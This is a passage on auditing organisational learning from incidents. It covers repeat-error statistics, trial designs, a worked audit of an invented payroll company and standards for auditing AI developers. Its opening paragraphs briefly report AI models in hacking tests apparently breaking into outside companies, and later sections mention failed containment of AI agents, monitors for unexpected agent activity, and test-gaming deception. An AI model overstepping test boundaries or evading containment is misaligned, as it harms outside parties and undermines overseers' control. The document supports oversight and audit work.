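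Exposure can be hard to establish for AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found its three July incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask which period, models and types of test the transcripts covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents.

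In August, Anthropic found one more incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The incident rate should count only runs with internet access, because a run without it could not have broken into an outside company. Dividing four incidents by all 481 million would therefore understate the rate. Exposure will change again now that Anthropic has restricted internet access during tests. A year without another visa application would show that the restriction works, but it would show little about what the model would do with access restored.

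The rise from three incidents to four came entirely from better searching. A reform often raises the count in the same way, because it encourages staff to report more and helps investigators recognise that a new event resembles an old one. The hospital can partly correct for this by removing the dates and asking someone to classify the events from both periods under the same rule. That doesn't recover events that nobody reported, so the hospital still needs an independent count of harm.

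Organisations also tend to start reforms after a bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one. Suppose 20 wards each average five repeats a year and differ only by luck. In a single year, the worst ward will typically have about nine. If the hospital reforms that ward, the ward can be expected to have about five the next year even if the reform does nothing. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A baseline of several years reduces the problem, particularly if it leaves out the year that prompted the reform.

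Rare errors, such as wrong-lens operations, can also seem to stop by chance. An error that happens once a year on average has a 37 percent chance of not happening in the next year and a 5 percent chance of not happening in the next three. Most managers can't wait three years, so they may have to count something more common or pool their figures with other hospitals that have made the same change.

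### From 12 repeats to 7

Suppose the hospital has dealt with all these problems. It had 12 repeats in the two years before the reform and 7 in the two years after, with the same number of patients and no change in reporting. This fall of 42 percent would look impressive in an annual report.

If the reform had no effect, each of the 19 repeats was equally likely to occur in either period. The chance of seven or fewer occurring after the reform is then the same as the chance of getting seven or fewer heads in 19 coin tosses, which is about 18 percent. This figure is one-sided, because it counts only falls and not rises of the same size. A reform with no effect would therefore produce a fall at least this large nearly one time in five, so the fall is weak evidence that the reform worked.

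The fall from 12 to 7 doesn't prove that the reform failed, either. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the true rate runs from a fall of about 80 percent to a rise of about 60 percent. Starting from 12, the hospital would have needed four repeats or fewer afterwards for the probability of so large a fall by chance to be below 5 percent. Even a reform that halved the true rate would probably miss that standard. With four times as much data and the same proportional fall, from 48 to 28, the probability would be between 1 and 2 percent.

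The coin-toss calculation also assumes the repeats were independent. If five of the original 12 came from one broken machine in a single week, it would be better to count them as one event. The comparison would then be between eight and seven.

### Introducing a reform in stages

A staggered start in random order would be a good test of strong corrective actions across hospitals, and it can also work inside one hospital. A hospital with 12 wards could choose three at random to start in January, three more in April, and so on until October. Researchers call this a *stepped-wedge* trial. A new reporting form or a bad winter should have a similar effect on wards that have started and wards still waiting, and the random order prevents managers from starting with the wards that have just had their worst year.

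Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) used this design to test the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9 percent of about 2,200 operations without the checklist to 11.5 percent of a similar number with it. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that difference could easily have been chance, because deaths were too rare for a trial of this size to measure the effect reliably.

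Staging has other limits. Nurses who move between wards may take the new method with them, which makes the reform look weaker than it is. If the reform encourages reporting, the wards that have it will record more errors. Tracking an error that the reform should not affect, such as late meals, helps. If late meals fall as much as repeat errors, something else probably explains both.

### When organisations learn from failure

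In the best-known long-run studies, researchers instead collect many years of records from an industry and ask whether past failures predict later performance.

Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan (2002) studied the accidents and lesser incidents of American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier events had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. The researchers argue that people search more widely when the causes are mixed, but tend to settle on a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, after a run of similar events. The benefit appeared mainly at specialist airlines.

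Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) did the same for organisations that launch rockets into orbit, using launches from 1957 to 2004. Past failures reduced the chance that a later launch would fail more than past successes did, and major failures reduced it more than minor ones. This fits the experiments in which people treated a near miss as a success. Part of the effect may arise because some launch programmes failed repeatedly and closed, leaving only the surviving programmes' launches in the later data.

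Individuals may learn differently. Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino (2013) followed 71 heart surgeons through about 6,500 operations with a new technique over ten years. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but more after their colleagues' failures than after their colleagues' successes. The researchers suggest that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances. (Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding misconduct in other papers, which she denies. This study was not among them.)

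The rocket and surgery results are compatible. A lost rocket usually leads to an investigation by many people, while a surgeon may be free to decide privately why a patient died. This difference would support having someone else review the case, but the researchers did not test that.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a single practice. After a crash, an airline may investigate, retrain its pilots, replace a manager and buy new equipment, while regulators impose changes of their own. The studies show the circumstances in which organisations improved after failures, but not how much a post-mortem contributed. The debrief experiments do isolate a practice, but they mostly measure performance soon afterwards.

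### Organisational forgetting

An organisation can also forget what it has learned. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during the Second World War. Yards needed less labour per ship as they gained experience, but the benefit faded quickly. The researchers estimated that a yard would retain only about 3 percent of its accumulated knowledge after a year without production.

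Peter Thompson (2007) studied the shipyards again with better data and estimated that they lost about 4 to 6 percent of their knowledge a month, which would leave roughly half after a year. The difference between the two studies' estimates is a good reason not to apply either rate to a hospital. Both studies also measured productivity rather than mistakes, and hospital staff who forget why they keep two drugs apart may work just as fast as before.

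Some studies have looked at errors themselves. Madsen and Desai found that the benefit of a failed launch faded more slowly than that of a successful one. Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) found that drug companies paid more attention to safety after a serious error but later drifted back towards innovation, which made another serious error more likely.

If other organisations behave in the same way, a safeguard is most at risk several years after the accident that prompted it, when the people who remember the accident have left and the precaution looks like an unnecessary expense. A count covering only the last 12 months will miss these repeats, so an organisation should keep its list of known causes for much longer than a year and, each time an error recurs, record how long ago it learned the lesson.

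## Auditing the practices together

A count of repeat errors can show that an organisation isn't learning, but not why. Sometimes each practice works well on its own and errors return because findings don't pass from one to the next, so an audit has to cover the handoffs as well as the practices.

### Which handoffs to check

Five practices have 20 possible handoffs between them, counting each direction separately. A handoff is worth checking if the finding passed on would change what the receiving team does. Usually six or seven handoffs meet this criterion.

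| Question | Record to request | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do serious reports lead to a post-mortem? | The raw reports and the list of post-mortems | Some reports met the organisation's own trigger but led to no review |
| Do post-mortem lessons enter later red-team exercises? | The red team's plans, with dates | No plan includes a cause from a post-mortem, or the red team can't open the post-mortems |
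| Do red-team findings get owners and deadlines? | The red team's list of findings, with its edit history | The owner is a department, or someone has moved the deadline several times |
| Do investigators check what the red team already found? | The post-mortems and the red team's list | The cause of an incident was on the list, but the post-mortem doesn't mention it |
| Do badly missed forecasts trigger a review? | The original forecasts and the dates of any reviews | Large misses led to no review, or someone overwrote the original number |
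| Do independent reviewers see raw reports? | The reviewers' requests and what they received | They received summaries, or the managers under review chose the reports |
| Do closed actions get retested? | Test results dated after the change | The only evidence is an email from the owner |

For each question, the auditor takes a sample, as in a trace test, and counts how many findings passed from one practice to another. The auditor must first define terms such as "badly missed". An event could reasonably count as badly missed if it happened after forecasters gave it a 10 percent chance or less, or failed to happen after they gave it 90 percent or more.

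Matching two teams' records can take longer than expected because teams often use different words for the same thing. *Enhancing Learning from Incidents* (Flynn, 2018) describes an oil and gas company whose refinery staff called a type of equipment a "vessel". The staff who produced the oil called the same equipment a "tank" and used "vessel" to mean a ship. A keyword search would have missed many matches, so the auditor has to read at least some of the records.

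### A worked audit

Larkfield is an invented company with 600 employees that runs payroll for other firms. In March 2025 one of its programs stopped halfway through paying weekly wages. An operator restarted it, and 2,100 people were paid twice. The post-mortem found that the program kept no record of whom it had already paid. Engineers added one, and tests showed that it worked.

The same error then occurred in the programs that pay bonuses (September 2025), expenses (January 2026) and pensions (May 2026). Each time, investigators found the cause within ten days and engineers repaired the program. In September 2026 the board's audit committee asked why Larkfield kept paying people twice.

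A member of Larkfield's internal audit team and an engineer on loan from another company spent three weeks on the question in October. They limited the audit to the payment programs and to findings from 1 January 2025 to 30 June 2026. Before opening any records, they wrote down what would count as a pass. A post-mortem lesson passed, for example, if a later red-team plan included an attempt to reproduce the cause. If there were 30 or fewer cases, they checked them all, and otherwise they checked a random sample of 30.

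| Handoff | Cases checked | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reports to a post-mortem | All 26 | 24 | 92% |
| Post-mortem lessons to a later red-team exercise | All 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Red-team findings to an owner and a deadline | 30 of 62 | 29 | 97% |
| Red-team findings to a later post-mortem on the same weakness | All 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Badly missed forecasts to a review | All 6 | 5 | 83% |
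| Raw reports to outside reviewers who asked for them | All 25 | 25 | 100% |
| Closed actions to a retest | 30 of 140 | 26 | 87% |

The 18 lessons came from post-mortems that had finished before the latest red-team exercise and had found a cause the red team could test.

Each practice looked sound by itself. In June 2025 the red team found that the bonus, expenses and pension programs would all accept the same payment instruction twice. It called this weakness "replay" and rated it minor, because a thief could not use it to redirect money. Each finding had an owner and a deadline of June 2026, which company policy allowed for minor findings. In the post-mortems, the same weakness was called a "double run", so searching one team's records for the other team's term would have found nothing.

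The red team knew which programs were weak but did not know that an ordinary restart could cause the error. The investigators knew about restarts but thought they had repaired the only weak program. If the red team had read the March post-mortem, it could have rated its findings as serious. Under Larkfield's policy, that rating would have moved the deadline to July 2025, before all three repeats.

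The auditors therefore judged that the handoff from post-mortems to the red team was the weakest. They did not rely on the percentage alone, because a handoff that rarely fails can still be the most dangerous if it loses something important. They retested the four closed actions that nobody else had, and all four still worked.

Interviews explained the gap. Larkfield's lawyers had restricted access to the post-mortems in April 2025, after a client threatened to sue. The red team's leader assumed the operations department would pass on anything relevant, while the head of operations assumed the red team could still open the files.

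Restoring access, the obvious remedy, might not have been enough. Flynn describes a study by BP Shipping and the Keil Centre, a consultancy, of 30 managers who had helped apply the lessons of one incident. The researchers gave them a scenario with the same general features but a different technical and geographical setting, and only one manager recognised the parallel. Larkfield's red team might likewise have read about weekly wages without thinking of pensions.

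The auditors made two recommendations:

1. By 31 January 2027, the head of engineering should route every payment through one shared component that refuses a second payment with the same reference number.
2. From 1 November 2026, the red team's leader should have access to every post-mortem. Within two weeks of receiving one, the red team should try to reproduce its cause in every other payment program, and change the rating of any earlier finding that now looks more serious.

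The shared component is a strong corrective action, but it prevents only double payments. The second recommendation is weaker because it depends on people doing extra work, but it could also catch other kinds of error.

The auditors set the retest for 15 April 2027. They will stop and restart a test copy of each program at 60 different points and see whether it pays anyone twice. They will also check what the red team did with each new post-mortem. Only about six post-mortems are likely to have a testable cause by then, and even if all six pass, the true failure rate could be nearly 40 percent, so the auditors will repeat that check in October 2027.

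### How sure the auditors can be

A single confidence level for the whole audit would hide large differences between its conclusions. Larkfield's auditors could give these three:

| Conclusion | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No post-mortem lesson reached the red team's plans in this period | 98% | Someone may have passed on a lesson informally |
| Closing the gap in March 2025 would have prevented at least one repeat | 75% | The red team might have missed the connection |
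| The shared component will pass its test on 15 April 2027 | 80% | The project may be late |

The auditors checked all 18 lessons, so that result has no sampling error, though they could have misjudged a case. The results based on samples need a range. For example, 26 retests out of 30 means the true share for all closed actions could plausibly be from 69 to 96 percent. The probability for April is a forecast, which the audit committee can score later.

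The conclusions should also state the limits of the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives sample conclusions for audits of the most advanced AI developers. One states how long the audit lasted and what kind of access the auditors had, so that nobody mistakes three weeks of outside testing for a full inspection. Larkfield's auditors would have to add that they examined only recorded findings. They would need planted errors to learn how many go unnoticed.

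### Who should do the audit and what to ask staff

The auditor should not run any of the practices under review. In many organisations this rules out the safety office, because it organises the post-mortems and tracks the corrective actions. An internal audit team that reports to the board is often the best choice for a first audit. It already has access to the records and costs less than an outside firm.

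An internal team is less convincing to outsiders, and Brundage and colleagues think internal audit is not independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. They propose that lead auditors of AI developers should own no shares in the company they audit, and that people should have to wait before moving between auditing and working for a developer. Because many experts in the field own such shares, they would let those experts work on part of an audit if they disclose their holdings. A smaller company could exchange auditors with a similar firm, as Larkfield partly did.

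Auditors must be able to choose which records they see. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, that is, treat the refusal as evidence against the company. Financial auditors already have rules for such refusals.

Records show whether a finding arrived, but the auditor usually has to ask people why one didn't. The auditor should interview the sender and the receiver separately, because each may think the other is responsible. Questions about a recent event work best, because "When did you last change a test because of a post-mortem?" is harder to answer with a slogan than "Do you learn from post-mortems?"

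An anonymous survey can reach people the auditor has no time to interview. Suppose 57 of 80 engineers at Larkfield agreed that the company learns from its incidents, but only seven could describe a lesson from another team's post-mortem. The second question gives better evidence, because answering it requires knowledge rather than an opinion. The auditor could also give staff a short scenario that puts an old incident in a new setting, as in the study of 30 managers, and see who recognises it.

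The interviews are sometimes more favourable than the records. Two engineers may tell each other everything over lunch and write none of it down. That handoff works, but it will stop when one of them leaves.

### When the paperwork is better than the practice

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, while the daily work goes on much as before. They called this separation *decoupling*. It is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on documents, because an organisation may fully document a practice that it doesn't carry out.

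Surgical checklists provide some of the clearest evidence that records can overstate what staff do. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital. According to the hospital's records, staff had completed the checklist before every operation. The observers found that staff carried out an average of four of the 13 checks, and never all 13.

David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, before and after each introduced a surgical checklist. The hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but the death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which could have been chance, and complications hardly changed. In the Norwegian trial, complications fell by about two fifths. Perhaps many staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without making the checks. However, the researchers did not watch the operations,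 and some hospitals may already have been making most of the checks before they introduced the checklist.

Paperwork can also mislead the people meant to challenge it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a *safety case*, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". The review also found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

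An auditor can make such failures easier to detect by watching some of the work and choosing records at random. System logs are usually better evidence than minutes, because staff rarely write logs with an auditor in mind. Checking when someone created each file also helps. If a company wrote six months of meeting notes in the week before the audit, the auditor should ask to see the messages from the meetings themselves.

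### How an audit can make learning worse

An audit creates new targets, and managers may meet them in ways that defeat their purpose. As with corrective actions, a target for closing audit recommendations encourages managers to close the easy ones. Larkfield's managers could also close the second recommendation by giving the red team access to the post-mortems, even if nobody reads them. The board should therefore count only the recommendations that pass a retest.

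A target for sharing lessons can be just as harmful, because the easiest way to meet it is to email every post-mortem to everyone. Flynn reports that one large oil and gas company had about 150 incidents a year that could have been very serious. He compares an excess of safety messages to a control room where too many alarms sound at once. He distinguishes three kinds of message. A directive requires a specific action and confirmation that it is done. An alert lets the receiving team choose its response, but the team must record the choice. General information needs no response. An auditor should look for responses to directives and alerts, and ignore the number of messages sent.

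Legal caution can remove the evidence. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone preventing the next incident. Drawing on 69 interviews with experts on how companies respond to cyberattacks, Daniel Woods and colleagues (2023) found that lawyers in charge of a response often advised investigators not to write down recommended repairs or produce a formal report. The lawyers also restricted access to any documents that did exist.

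A company can reduce this conflict by keeping a short technical record of each cause, repair and test result, separate from any discussion of who is liable. Its lawyers can then restrict access to the liability discussion without hiding the technical record from the red team. Some companies will still resist keeping such a record because it might reach a court. Laws can reduce that risk. In the United States, for example, nobody can use a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although the underlying facts remain available.

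Audits can also frighten people. Tracing a lost finding usually leads to the last person who had it. If managers punish that person, staff will record fewer findings, and the next audit may look better because there are fewer to lose. Auditors should report results by handoff, without names, and check whether the number of named reports falls after the audit.

### Standards for auditing an AI developer

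In late 2026, an auditor of an AI developer can choose from several published standards and proposals, but they cover different parts of the audit.

The newest is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It recommends that they define severity scores for incidents and near misses, run drills, have both people and AI systems attack their controls before using them, and test the monitors meant to detect unexpected activity. According to Hoefer, it also calls for root cause analysis and after-action reports.

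The seventh practice, which asks developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity, is the most relevant to whether fixes work. OpenAI's failed repair in July shows why this matters. A check before restarting is only partial evidence that a fix works, because a later software update could reopen the same route.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that have signed it to report the cause of any serious incident, and what they did in response, to a regulator. It also requires them to assess whether the safeguards they rely on work as planned and whether anyone could get around them. This requirement applies to safeguards in general, so an auditor would have to check that the company assessed the one that failed. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that developers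 of models that could pose "systemic risks" must also give external evaluators free access to test them.

Brundage and colleagues have published the most detailed proposal for audits. They define four levels of assurance and describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What auditors could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in documents |
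| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Differences between policy and practice in the areas examined |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

An audit of handoffs needs at least the second level, at which auditors can read records of decisions, escalated concerns and previous incidents, and interview staff from several departments. At the first level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them and cannot detect a gap between its documents and its practice. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to become feasible by the middle of that year, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest.

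Even the second level assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss such deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors run their tests where the company cannot watch or influence them.

The proposal also includes reviews after serious incidents, to test whether the company put its controls in place and made suitable decisions about risk. A control can be in place and still fail, so the auditor should also try to reproduce the original error.

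Standards for other technology companies can fill part of the gap. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, asks companies to write after-action reports and make sure that "lessons learned are persistently incorporated". FedRAMP's *Incident Response* (2026) also requires companies to keep reviewing whether their response procedures are effective. These requirements were not designed for AI agents, but because lessons must be incorporated "persistently", an auditor has a reason to check a fix again after it has passed its first test.

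| Standard or proposal | Status | Does it ask for proof that fixes worked? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary guidance | Yes for containment, before agents resume |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, supporting a binding law | Partly, through assessments of whether safeguards work |
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Partly, through reviews of whether controls are in place |
| FedRAMP | Condition of federal approval | Partly, through lasting use of lessons and reviews of procedures |

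These documents may soon change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports plans to update the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyberattacks and to explore new resources for AI developers. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI.) An auditor should therefore record which version of a standard the company had to meet.

None of the four is designed around handoffs, so the auditor would have to combine them with questions like those asked at Larkfield. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could start with the pause that ended on 1 October 2026 and request the tests staff ran before work resumed, the July findings they used to design those tests, and the results of any repeat tests since.
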